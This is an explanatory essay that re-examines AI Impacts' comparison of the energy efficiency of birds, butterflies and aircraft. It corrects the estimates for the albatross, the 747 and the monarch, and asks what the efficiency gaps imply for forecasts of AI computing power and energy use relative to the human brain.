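# Aircraft and bird energy efficiency as evidence about AI and the brain

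## The question the flight comparison was meant to answer

In late 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a comparison of how far animals and aircraft travel on a given amount of energy. Ronny Fernandez was the primary author, and Katja Grace edited the pages. Grace announced the last of them on 11 December in a post, *Flights of wonder*, in which she wrote that evolution "mostly won".

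The comparison covers two animals, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, and nine machines. Six are ordinary aeroplanes, from the Wright Flyer to the Boeing 747-400. The other three are a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears an engine and propeller); the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel; and The Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. Each flyer has its own page of calculations. The albatross page, by Fernandez (2020), is dated 25 November. The summary, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), followed on 10 December and lists all eleven results together.

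AI Impacts studied flight because it wanted to compare human engineers with natural selection on problems both had solved, and to use the result to inform expectations about how future AI will perform relative to biological minds. Natural selection has no aims, but its products can be measured against an engineer's.

The plan for this work is a year older than the flight pages and much larger. In AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) there are 32 candidate problems, among them swimming, jumping, pumping blood, sticking to surfaces, detecting sound and storing energy. For each, the group meant to find the best natural and the best engineered solution and then ask five things:

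- how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's performance, then to match it, double it and so on;
- what the curve of engineering progress looked like around the point where it drew level;
- how efficient the first machines to draw level were, per unit of energy or mass, beside the best natural designs;
- how long engineers then needed to find a more efficient design;
- how closely the first successful machines resembled the natural ones.

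Those answers could help forecast the cost of running AI. If engineers usually matched an animal's performance decades before its energy efficiency, early human-level AI would probably be expensive to run.

The flight pages report a gap in efficiency but don't answer the questions about timing. The other 31 problems have no pages in the series. The index on the AI Impacts wiki lists twelve flyers and the summary. AI Impacts added the twelfth flyer, a solar-powered drone, in October 2022, in *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022). The wider project is still listed on the group's site under *Research in progress*, with a note that it has no results yet.

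### Energy, power and computing speed

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by one metre. A kilojoule is a thousand joules, and a gram of sugar holds about 17 kilojoules. A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) and most of the literature. That is about 1,700 kilojoules a day, almost the same as a wandering albatross at rest, which uses 1,833 kilojoules a day by the figure Fernandez adopted.

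AI studies measure energy in watt-hours, each equal to 3,600 joules. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy that AI systems use in operation, estimates that a short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about a minute. A task delegated to an AI agent takes about 150 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about seven and a half hours, though this estimate is rough, with a range from 60 to 290 watt-hours.

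An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. The number 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

Computing speed is often measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Brains don't do arithmetic in this form, but one can estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do a brain's work. The best-known attempt is by Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

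Carlsmith's main method starts from synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each nerve cell fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. After weighing other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under ten percent.

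Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge like that, but gives little evidence about the minimum number needed.

The number is also uncertain. Wang describes a model by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo that puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about six thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, doubt that anyone can yet state the brain's efficiency in watts per operation, partly because biological computing is analog. Below, 10^15 is only a convenient round number.

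### The inference from flight to the brain

Reduced to its simplest form, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Measure the efficiency gap in flight, meaning the ratio between the best natural and the best engineered score on one stated metric.
2. Suppose that the gap between evolution and engineers is similar on other problems, thinking included.
3. Apply the gap to the brain, to estimate what a machine would need in order to do the same work.

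If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine ten times less efficient would need 10^16 FLOP/s to match it, and one a thousand times less efficient would need 10^18.

In 2020, the speed of the most powerful computer anyone could buy fell between those two numbers. Carlsmith lists a V100, then a common AI chip, at about $10,000 for up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer at about $1 billion for roughly 4 × 10^17. On paper, a hundred V100s, costing $1 million, would reach 10^16, but Fugaku would fall short of 10^18 by more than half. A forecaster who believed in the tenfold gap would have concluded that sufficient hardware already existed many times over, while one who believed in the thousandfold gap would have concluded that one of the most expensive computers in the world was still too small.

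The flight comparison does not settle which of them to believe, because the best animal was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine on one of AI Impacts' metrics and 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient on the other.

The arithmetic is simple, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that gaps resemble one another. A ratio has no units, so it can multiply any quantity, even an unrelated one. The flight ratio compares distance travelled per unit of energy, whereas FLOP/s measures computing speed. A machine might need ten times as many operations as Carlsmith's estimate while using very little energy on each.

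In its 2019 plan, AI Impacts proposed a sensible way to test the supposition. It would look for patterns across many design problems, and the more consistently a pattern appeared, the more strongly it would expect AI to fit that pattern. If natural blood pumps, adhesives and light detectors had all been about five times better than artificial ones, a factor of five would have been a reasonable guess for brains. Flight alone can't establish such a pattern, because it gives a single value for the gap (or two, since the metrics disagree) and no information about how much the gap varies between problems.

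### Whether, when, and at what energy cost

People who compare AI to aircraft tend to conflate three questions: whether machines can do the task at all, when they will, and how much energy they will use. Each can be answered for flight, but the answer to one doesn't predict the answers to the others.

Nobody needed an energy calculation to establish that machines can fly, or that they can now do a good deal of mental work. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) takes it as given that language models hold conversations and complete code, and examines how much energy they use.

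Kokotajlo's January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which cites the AI Impacts table, makes the most developed use of the flight case to argue about when advanced AI will arrive. Kokotajlo and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for the power-to-weight ratio of engines built before and after the Wright brothers' flight. The ratio rose steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle. The aeroplanes of that period flew despite being far less energy-efficient than birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's efficiency is close to worthless as an argument that advanced AI is far away, unless one also shows that AI needs such efficiency and that engineers will struggle to achieve it.

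This is a good argument, but it depends on having picked the right key variable, and Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence. For flight, we know in hindsight that power-to-weight ratio mattered a great deal. For AI, Kokotajlo proposes the size of a neural network and the length of its training. Even if that proposal is wrong, a large gap in energy efficiency doesn't rule out an early arrival, because a machine can work while wasting energy.

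Timing also depends on more than hardware. Carlsmith stresses that someone with a computer fast enough to run a brain-like system would still have to create the system, and that training one means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, trained on about five million games.

The AI Impacts figures are about energy use. This affects what jobs people will give a machine more than whether the machine will exist. Olin-Ammentorp's example is that a Boeing 747 carries hundreds of people across an ocean, but until drones appeared, no aeroplane could take over the carrier pigeon's job of delivering one small item.

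Whether AI or the brain uses less energy depends on what one counts as output. The brain draws far less power, at 20 watts against hundreds for a single H100 processor, but power draw doesn't measure how much work each does. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on H100-class hardware use less than that. They do so by answering many users at once, which divides the energy needed to move the model's data through memory among those users.

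For learning, the brain is again more energy-efficient than AI. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) put the energy that brains use to learn and adapt over a lifetime orders of magnitude below what AI systems use. Anyone who infers a gap between AI and the brain from the gap between aircraft and birds has to specify which of these quantities they mean.

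### An argument without figures

People were drawing conclusions from the efficiency of aircraft long before AI Impacts estimated it. In June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly gain control of much of the world. Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the subject in the thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

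One commenter there wrote that humans reached the Moon soon after inventing the aeroplane, yet human flight remained less sophisticated and much less efficient than that of birds and insects. By analogy, AI might reach human level fairly soon after researchers invent a general form of it, and pass that level in some areas, without being especially fast or efficient or able to take over the world shortly afterwards.

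That passage contains all three questions, and its conclusion about taking over the world relies on the claim about efficiency. Someone replied that aeroplanes are faster than birds and better at moving freight, and the commenter answered that birds are more energy efficient and manoeuvrable. The commenter was then asked for energy efficiency figures. The person asking said a fair comparison should either hold speed equal or use the energy each flyer needs to move a kilogram one kilometre at the speed that suits it best.

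The commenter had no such figures and offered lifting capacity instead. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, so it can take off at more than 1.75 times its unladen weight. The maximum take-off weight of a cargo version of the 747 is almost double its empty weight. These figures don't measure energy use, and they favour the bird only slightly, if at all. The commenter then turned to manoeuvrability and the eagle's ability to snatch prey from a mountainside or from under water.

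The request was a good one. AI Impacts used two measures nine years later, and one of them, a flyer's mass times the distance it travels per unit of energy, is the inverse of the measure the request named.

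## Calculating how efficiently an animal or aircraft flies

Repeating the comparison takes only simple arithmetic. One chooses an efficiency metric and a set of animals and aircraft, finds each one's speed and rate of energy use, and calculates its efficiency with both optimistic and pessimistic inputs. One then compares the best animal with the best aircraft.

### Choosing a metric

AI Impacts used two metrics. *Distance per energy* is how far a flyer travels on a unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). *Mass-distance per energy*, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J), is the distance per energy multiplied by the flyer's mass in kilograms and divided by 1,000.

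Distance per energy counts a kilometre flown by a butterfly the same as a kilometre flown by an airliner. Mass-distance per energy accounts for mass, but it counts all the mass in the air equally, including a 747's wings and fuel as well as its passengers. *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, a page by C21 Project on a physics teaching site at the University of British Columbia, gives the mass of a long-haul 747-300 as 0.8 tonnes per seat, so most of the mass moved is the aircraft and its fuel.

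One could measure many other things, such as the energy used to turn, climb, land or stay aloft. Hovering, a hummingbird's main skill, scores zero on both metrics. AI Impacts compared only heavier-than-air flyers that power themselves, but allowed them to glide for part of the way.

### Choosing the flyers

AI Impacts picked its entries informally. The researchers began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. They chose these two animals because both are famous for long journeys and their bodies are quite different. They were surprised that all three scored similarly on mass-distance per energy, so they looked for machines designed with fuel efficiency in mind and found the paramotor, the Gossamer Albatross and The Spirit of Butt's Farm. They also included several other aeroplanes "for reasons that are now obscure". They wanted to include very small drones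 but found no data on them.

None of the three machines from the second search beat the 747 on mass-distance per energy. This is less surprising given their other constraints. The paramotor's pilots were seeking a record open only to paramotors, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person. Comparing the best of nine machines with the better of only two animals also probably favours the machines slightly.

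### The wandering albatross

Fernandez used an average ground speed of 12 metres per second. Richardson, Wakefield and Phillips (2018) found this speed by tracking birds with GPS over the Southern Ocean, and reported it in *Flight speed and performance of the wandering albatross with respect to wind*.

Energy use takes more steps. Adams, Brown and Nagy reported in 1986 that free-ranging albatrosses use 3,354 kilojoules a day, which is 1.83 times their basal metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses at complete rest). They put the cost of flight at 2.35 times the basal rate. From these figures Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, calculated as follows:

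- Basal rate: 3,354 ÷ 1.83 = 1,833 kJ per day.
- Flight: 1,833 × 2.35 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 0.050 kJ per second.
- Distance per energy: 12 ÷ 0.050 = 240 m/kJ.
- Mass-distance per energy: 240 m/kJ times a mass of 5.9 to 12.7 kg = 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.

The last step is flawed because it assigns the same energy use to all adult albatrosses, even though their weights range from 5.9 to 12.7 kg. The high score of 3.0 depends on this assumption.

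The energy figure seems to fit a bird weighing roughly 8 kg. *Basal Metabolic Rate and Energy Expenditure During Incubation in the Wandering Albatross* (Brown and Adams, 1984) measured the oxygen consumption of four birds in an airtight chamber over 24 hours. The birds weighed 8.13 kg on average and had a basal rate of 1,755 kJ a day, close to the 1,833 kJ that Fernandez used. At that weight, a bird covering 240 m/kJ scores about 1.95 kg·m/J.

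A later study lets us check this result without guessing the birds' weight. In *The foraging behaviour and energetics of wandering albatrosses brooding chicks*, Arnould, Briggs and colleagues (1996) tracked ten birds by satellite and measured their energy use with doubly labelled water, a method based on how quickly the body loses labelled hydrogen and oxygen. Males and females both used 341 kJ per kilogram of body mass per day. They flew 1,448 km in an average of 4.12 days at sea. Dividing that distance by the energy used per kilogram over the same period gives 1.0 kg·m/J.

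This calculation attributes all the energy the birds used on the trip to flight, even though they were not flying 40 percent of the time. If flight accounts for 60 percent of the energy, the score rises to 1.7. It could be somewhat higher, because birds that spent more time in the air didn't use noticeably more energy, and Arnould and colleagues inferred that flying is not an albatross's most energy-intensive activity at sea. A score between 1.7 and 2.0 therefore seems a better estimate than the full range of 1.4 to 3.0.

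### The Boeing 747-400

An aeroplane's efficiency is easier to calculate because airlines record fuel use. According to *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020), a 747-400 burns 10.77 kg of fuel per kilometre on a medium-haul flight, and aviation fuel holds about 44 megajoules (44,000 kJ) per kilogram.

- Energy per kilometre: 10.77 × 44 = 474 MJ.
- Distance per energy: 1,000 m ÷ 474,000 kJ = 0.0021 m/kJ.
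- Mass-distance per energy: 0.0021 m/kJ times a mass of 183,523 to 396,893 kg = 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J.

The lower mass is the aircraft's operating empty weight, which leaves out passengers, cargo and usable fuel, so a 747 can't fly at that weight. The higher mass is the maximum take-off weight, and the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. In C21 Project's *Air Transport*, a 747-400 on a very long flight starts at 400 tonnes and ends at 250, for an average of 325. The physicist David MacKay used a similar mass, 319 tonnes, for a model of the 747 in a chapter that Life Itself hosts online.

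A heavier aeroplane burns more fuel per kilometre, so putting 325 tonnes into Fernandez's calculation also requires changing the fuel figure. The C21 Project's figures for the long flight are 200,000 litres of fuel at 36 MJ per litre over 13,450 km, or 535 MJ per kilometre instead of 474. Together, the long-haul mass and fuel use give 0.61 kg·m/J. (The project's page prints a result equivalent to 0.56, but its inputs give 0.61.) The 0.61 figure happens to be the midpoint of Fernandez's range, although one end of that range corresponds to a flight that could not take place.

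### The monarch butterfly

The monarch's score is the least certain of the three, because a migrating monarch switches between ways of flying that differ enormously in cost. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) distinguishes three of them for a butterfly of 0.6 grams:

| Way of flying | Speed (m/s) | Energy use (J/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Soaring on rising air | 2.5–3.6 | 0.0014–0.0056 |
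| Cruising | 5 | 0.035 |
| Fast flapping | 13.9 | 0.14 |

The high estimate assumes that the butterfly soars 85 percent of the time and cruises for the rest. The biologists David Gibo and Megan Pallett saw butterflies soar for 83.5 percent of their flight time on a favourable September day in Ontario. In an average second, the butterfly soars 3.06 metres using 0.0012 joules and cruises 0.75 metres using 0.0052 joules. In total, it travels 3.81 metres using 0.0064 joules, or about 600,000 m/kJ. Cruising uses about 80 percent of the energy in only 15 percent of the time, so a small error in the share of soaring changes the result a lot.

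For the low estimate, AI Impacts assumed that the butterfly soars half the time and flaps fast the other half, and doubled the highest figure for energy used in soaring, to 0.0112 joules per second. On average, the butterfly then flies 8.2 metres and uses 0.076 joules each second, which is about 100,000 m/kJ. Multiplying these distances per unit of energy by the butterfly's mass gives 0.065 to 0.36 kg·m/J for the two cases.

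The low estimate is less pessimistic than it looks because it uses a flapping speed of 13.9 metres per second, or 50 km/h. That is a ground speed that Gibo and Pallett estimated on some days, and a monarch's airspeed in vigorous flight is nearer 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, the low estimate would be about 90,000 m/kJ.

A more serious weakness is that the metabolic rate comes from a different kind of butterfly. AI Impacts could not find the rate for a flying monarch, so it used 837 joules per gram per hour, the lowest value that a researcher named Zebe measured in a *Vanessa* butterfly in 1954. The other energy figures are fractions of this one, with cruising at a quarter and soaring at between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth. If the true rate for monarchs is twice as high, all of the monarch's scores halve.

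Biologists have since measured monarchs directly. Pocius, Cibotti and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of larval host plant species on dispersal traits and free-flight energetics*, raised caterpillars on eight species of milkweed and recorded the carbon dioxide that the adults gave off while flying in a chamber. The energy the adults used in flight depended on which species they had eaten as caterpillars. Tenger‐Trolander, Julick and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonal plasticity in morphology and metabolism*, measured the metabolic rates of 179 monarchs at rest and in maximal flight. Anyone repeating the calculation could replace the borrowed figure with theirs, but would still have to estimate how much of a migration the butterfly spends soaring, which can't be measured in a chamber.

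### The results

These are the scores for all eleven flyers, in order of distance per energy:

| Flyer | Mass (kg) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass-distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.0006 | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| The Spirit of Butt's Farm | 2.7–5.0 | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 100 | 2.0–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
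| Paramotor, two people | 160–284 | 0.36 | 0.058–0.10 |
| Wright Model B | 360–570 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.036–0.12 |
| Wright Flyer | 274–338 | 0.080–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| P-51 Mustang | 3,465–5,488 | 0.073–0.092 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Vickers Vimy | 3,200–5,000 | 0.025–0.050 | 0.081–0.25 |
| Airbus A320 | 42,600–78,000 | 0.0078 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 183,523–396,893 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

For the Wright Model B and the Vickers Vimy, dividing one score by the other gives the aircraft's mass. The table leaves out the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S. AI Impacts later gave it a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, which counts only one battery charge.

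The estimates for several of the other machines also rest on guesses. Nobody recorded the power output of the Gossamer Albatross's pilot, so Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross*, assumed 200 to 318 watts, although according to one of the paper's sources the craft needed about 300 watts even in still air. For the paramotor, Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of paramotors*, assumed that the crew burned all of the 7.5 kg of fuel that the record's rules allowed, and estimated their weight from the normal range for men. The Mustang's fuel economy comes from an untitled wartime table, which Fernandez (2020) presumed described the right aircraft. These guesses don't change the main results, because none of these machines is the best on either metric.

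The albatross is the most efficient animal measured by mass-distance per energy, and the 747 is the most efficient machine. Dividing the albatross's lowest score by the 747's highest gives an efficiency gap of 1.7, and dividing its highest by the 747's lowest gives 7.7. AI Impacts rounds these figures to 2 and 8. Measured by distance per energy, the most efficient animal is the monarch butterfly and the most efficient machine is The Spirit of Butt's Farm.

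The first range is wider than it needs to be, because its upper end assumes that a 12.7 kg albatross uses as much energy as an average one and that the 747 carries no people or fuel. With 1.7 to 2.0 kg·m/J for the albatross and 0.61 for the 747, the albatross is about three times as efficient.

### The physics of steady flight

For an aircraft in level flight at constant speed, mass-distance per energy depends on only two properties of the aircraft, its lift-to-drag ratio and its conversion efficiency. The lift-to-drag ratio is lift divided by air resistance. In still air, it equals the metres an aircraft glides forward for each metre of height it loses. Conversion efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful propulsive work.

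In steady level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight, which is its mass times gravitational acceleration, *g* (9.8 metres per second squared). Thrust equals drag. If the lift-to-drag ratio is 18, drag is one-eighteenth of the weight, and the engines have to push with that much force over the whole distance. The work they do is therefore mass × *g* × distance ÷ 18. If they turn 35 percent of the fuel's energy into this work, the fuel burned must contain the work divided by 0.35. Rearranging gives:

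**mass × distance ÷ energy = conversion efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ *g***

For the 747, C21 Project uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and an efficiency of 0.35, which give 0.35 × 18 ÷ 9.8 = 0.64 kg·m/J. Its other page uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 at cruising speed and an efficiency of about a third, which give 0.58. The long-haul fuel figures gave 0.61, so the formula works well for this aircraft.

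It also exposes a mistake in the table. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) puts the engine's efficiency at 24.5 percent. With that engine, a score of at most 0.061 kg·m/J implies a lift-to-drag ratio of at most about 2.5, ignoring propeller losses. C21 Project lists a maximum ratio of 8 for a Curtiss flying boat from about 1920. The mistake is probably the speed used for the Flyer, 4.4 metres per second, which was its speed over the ground. Its airspeed was higher because the Wrights were flying into a strong headwind.

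AI Impacts noticed that scores on mass-distance per energy fall in a fairly narrow band, and suggested that the band is "natural for some reason". The midpoints of the eleven ranges differ by a factor of about 50, compared with more than a hundred million for distance per energy. The formula helps explain why, since conversion efficiency can't exceed one and engineers have taken decades to improve either it or the lift-to-drag ratio much. C21 Project reports that engine efficiency roughly doubled in 50 years, from 17 to 35 percent, while maximum lift-to-drag ratios rose from about 14 for a Boeing 247 of the 1930s to about 20 for a Boeing 767 of the 1980s.

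Since mass doesn't appear on the right-hand side, a bird and an airliner with the same two numbers get the same score. They can also fly equally far if fuel makes up the same share of their weight. In C21 Project's example, which follows MacKay, the range of a 747 calculated this way is 11,400 km, about the same as the longest non-stop flight by a bird.

The formula doesn't limit the albatross or the soaring monarch in the same way, because both take energy from moving air, and AI Impacts didn't count that energy.

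### The effect of size

Distance per energy is mass-distance per energy divided by mass, so a flyer can score high on distance per energy just by being small. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) derive the same relationship from the drag equations, showing that the energy for a flight rises in proportion to both mass and distance.

Distance per energy can be a misleading measure of how well an aircraft is designed. An A320 flies nearly four times as far as a 747 on a kilojoule, but it has about a fifth of the mass, and the 747 is slightly ahead on mass-distance per energy. Sorting the whole table by distance per energy also puts it nearly in order of mass. The most striking exception is the albatross, which weighs more than The Spirit of Butt's Farm but travels more than seven times as far per kilojoule.

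A monarch butterfly travels 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per kilojoule as the model aeroplane did, or about 11,000 times as far at the midpoint of the monarch's efficiency range. *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm* (Fernandez, 2020) lists the model's mass as 4.987 kg with a full tank and 2.705 kg with an empty one. The midpoint is 3.85 kg, the mass of about 6,400 monarchs. Dividing 11,000 by 6,400 to adjust for mass leaves a factor of 1.7 for everything else, including aerodynamics, muscles, engine and soaring. Across the monarch's full efficiency range, this factor runs from about 0.5 to 3, so the butterfly may be less efficient for its mass than the model.

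The missing drones matter because a machine with the mass of a monarch and the same mass-distance per energy as The Spirit of Butt's Farm would travel about 200,000 m/kJ, well within the range of estimates for the monarch. It would close the thousandfold gap in distance per energy without any improvement in mass-distance per energy.

Building such a machine might be very hard. C21 Project observes that small flyers such as sparrows and balsa gliders tend to fly less well than large ones, and a tiny engine might waste more of its fuel. Evolution has produced a 0.6-gram butterfly that can cross much of a continent. The lightest machine in the table weighs thousands of times as much, so the comparison has no data on how well engineers do at the butterfly's size.

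## Deciding which energy counts: wind and sunlight

The wandering albatross's scores are too high for food to be its only source of energy in flight. Its lift-to-drag ratio is about 20, so by the steady-flight formula, a score of 1.7 to 2.0 kg·m/J would require its muscles to turn 83 to 98 percent of the energy in its food into thrust. Fernandez's highest score for it, 3.0, would require 147 percent.

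The missing energy comes from the wind, which AI Impacts left out of the scores. This choice is defensible, but it determines which flyer scores best. Without the wind, the albatross is about as efficient as the Boeing 747.

### How an albatross takes energy from the wind

Albatrosses use dynamic soaring. Friction with the sea slows the wind near the surface, and a bird can gain speed by moving between this slow air and the faster air above. The largest albatrosses have travelled this way for over 13 days at 950 km a day, according to *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting*.

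Sachs, Traugott and colleagues (2012), in *Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost*, attached GPS loggers to 20 wandering albatrosses in the Kerguelen archipelago and worked out the birds' positions ten times a second. The birds never flew in straight lines. They repeated a cycle that took about 15 seconds and ranged from the surface to a height of about 15 metres:

1. The bird climbs into the wind.
2. Near the top, it turns until the wind is behind it.
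3. It descends with the wind.
4. Just above the water, it turns back into the wind.

In a simplified example of where the speed comes from, the air near the water is still, a wind of 5 metres per second blows above it, and the bird loses no speed to drag or climbing.

| Stage | Speed over the water (m/s) | Speed through the air (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading upwind, in the still air | 16 | 16 |
| After climbing into the wind | 16 | 21 |
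| After turning downwind | 26 | 21 |
| After descending into the still air | 26 | 26 |

The bird has gained 10 metres per second, twice the speed of the wind, without flapping. It can keep doing this as long as drag takes away no more than 10 metres per second in each cycle.

The example also explains an apparent disagreement about where the bird gains its energy. Sachs and colleagues measured speed relative to the Earth and found the gain in the upper turn. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight*, measured speed relative to the air and found it in the climb and the descent, as Lord Rayleigh had in 1883. Both findings are right, because the middle column of the table rises during the turn and the right-hand column rises during the climb and the descent.

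Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the bird's energy relative to the air:

**rate of energy gain = ½ × m × U² × σ × sin 2γ × sin ψ − D × U**

Here *m* is the bird's mass, *U* its airspeed and *D* its drag. The symbol σ is the increase in wind speed per metre of height, γ is the angle of climb, and ψ is 90 degrees when the bird heads straight into the wind and −90 degrees when it heads straight downwind. In a uniform wind, however strong, σ is zero and the bird only loses energy. It gains the most by climbing at 45 degrees straight upwind or diving at 45 degrees straight downwind, but neither takes it far across the wind. Chen and colleagues found that albatrosses alternate within each cycle between gathering energy and using it to travel towards their destination.

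Rayleigh predicted that albatrosses would turn in half-circles, but in a model by Gabriel Bousquet and colleagues at MIT, a series of small turns worked better, with each turn gaining a little airspeed and losing little to drag. GPS tracks showed an average turn of about 60 degrees, according to MIT News' *Engineers identify key to albatross' marathon flight*.

Dynamic soaring doesn't take much wind. Richardson and Wakefield (2022), in *Observations and models of across-wind flight speed of the wandering albatross*, calculated a minimum wind speed of just over 3 metres per second, yet some of the birds they tracked flew in winds of only 2. They suggest these birds got extra energy from air rising over waves. Albatrosses usually sit on the water when the wind is low and the waves are small.

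### The albatross without wind

Sachs and colleagues estimate that an 8.5 kg albatross with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 needs 81 watts of mechanical power to fly at 70 km/h in still air. By Fernandez's figures, a flying albatross burns only about 50 watts of food energy, and its muscles waste much of that as heat.

The steady-flight formula gives a rough score for an albatross that gets no help from the wind, assuming its flight muscles turn 20 to 25 percent of food energy into useful work. That range is an assumption about muscle in general and was not measured in an albatross for this purpose.

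- Low estimate: 0.20 × 20 ÷ 9.8 = 0.41 kg·m/J.
- High estimate: 0.25 × 20 ÷ 9.8 = 0.51 kg·m/J.

These are new calculations, not published results. They put the albatross slightly below the 0.61 kg·m/J of a long-haul 747 but within AI Impacts' range of 0.39 to 0.83 for that aircraft. The lift-to-drag ratio is uncertain too. Richardson and Wakefield give about 21, while *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021) lists three theoretical predictions of 14, 21 and 23. Across that range, the windless albatross scores between 0.29 and 0.59.

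The estimate assumes that an albatross flaps continuously, as a goose does, but no real albatross could make this flight. Richardson and Wakefield point out that the species lacks the muscle to keep flapping for long periods, and that a lock in its shoulder holds its wings out so that soaring takes little effort.

One could instead count the wind's energy too. An 8.5 kg albatross needs about 4.2 joules per metre to overcome drag, and it burns another 4.2 joules per metre in food. Counting both roughly halves its score, to about 1.0, which is still higher than the 747's. But this method treats a joule of work from the wind as equal to a joule of jet fuel, and a 747's engines burn nearly three joules of fuel for each joule of work they do in pushing the plane.

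Measurements on wild birds confirm that the wind saves them a lot of work, although they don't give a replacement score. For *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance in two ocean basins*, Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2025) fitted trackers and motion sensors to 370 albatrosses of five species. Birds that soared using both wind and waves flapped 89 to 93 percent fewer times per hour. The three Southern Ocean species, including the wandering albatross, relied more on wind, and the two North Pacific species more on swell.

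Flaps are only a proxy for energy use, because soaring also takes energy. In *Dynamic soaring decouples dynamic body acceleration and energetics in albatrosses*, Conners, Green and colleagues (2024) recorded heart rates in 26 birds of two smaller species and used them to estimate oxygen consumption. Soaring birds used more energy the faster they turned, though turning took far less energy than flapping. A 90 percent cut in flapping therefore saves less than 90 percent of the energy.

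Leaving out the wind's energy makes sense if the question is how much an albatross has to eat. Using the wind is also part of what evolution achieved, since the bird's wings and shoulders are suited to it. But engineers can use the wind too. MIT News describes contests in which engineless model gliders circle between fast and sheltered air behind a mountain at over 500 miles per hour. They burn no fuel, so their distance per unit of fuel is infinite. AI Impacts requires entries to power themselves, which excludes these gliders but not an albatross that gets most of its thrust from the wind.

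The monarch butterfly's best score also depends on moving air. A monarch that only cruised, at the speed and energy use AI Impacts assumed, would score 0.086 kg·m/J. That is about a quarter of its best score and equal to the lowest estimate for The Spirit of Butt's Farm, though the monarch would still travel over 4,000 times as far per kilojoule as that model aeroplane. Wind can change which flyer scores highest on mass-distance per energy, but it makes little difference to the comparison of distance per energy, because the butterfly's tiny mass matters far more there.

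### The solar-powered Zephyr S

The Airbus Zephyr S, the drone that AI Impacts added in 2022, also takes energy from its surroundings. It weighs 75 kg and flies in the stratosphere. AI Impacts calculated its scores as follows:

- Battery energy: 24 kg × 435 watt-hours per kg = 10,440 watt-hours, or about 37,600 kJ.
- Distance per energy: 56,000 km ÷ 37,600 kJ = 1,490 m/kJ.
- Mass-distance per energy: 1,490 m/kJ times a mass of 75 kg = 111.7 kg·m/J.

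The Zephyr's 37,600 kJ is a single battery charge, but the sun recharged the battery every day. Counting only that charge is like counting only the first meal of an albatross that flew around the world. Counting this way makes the Zephyr seem 37 to 80 times as efficient as the albatross, which would mean that engineers easily beat evolution on this metric.

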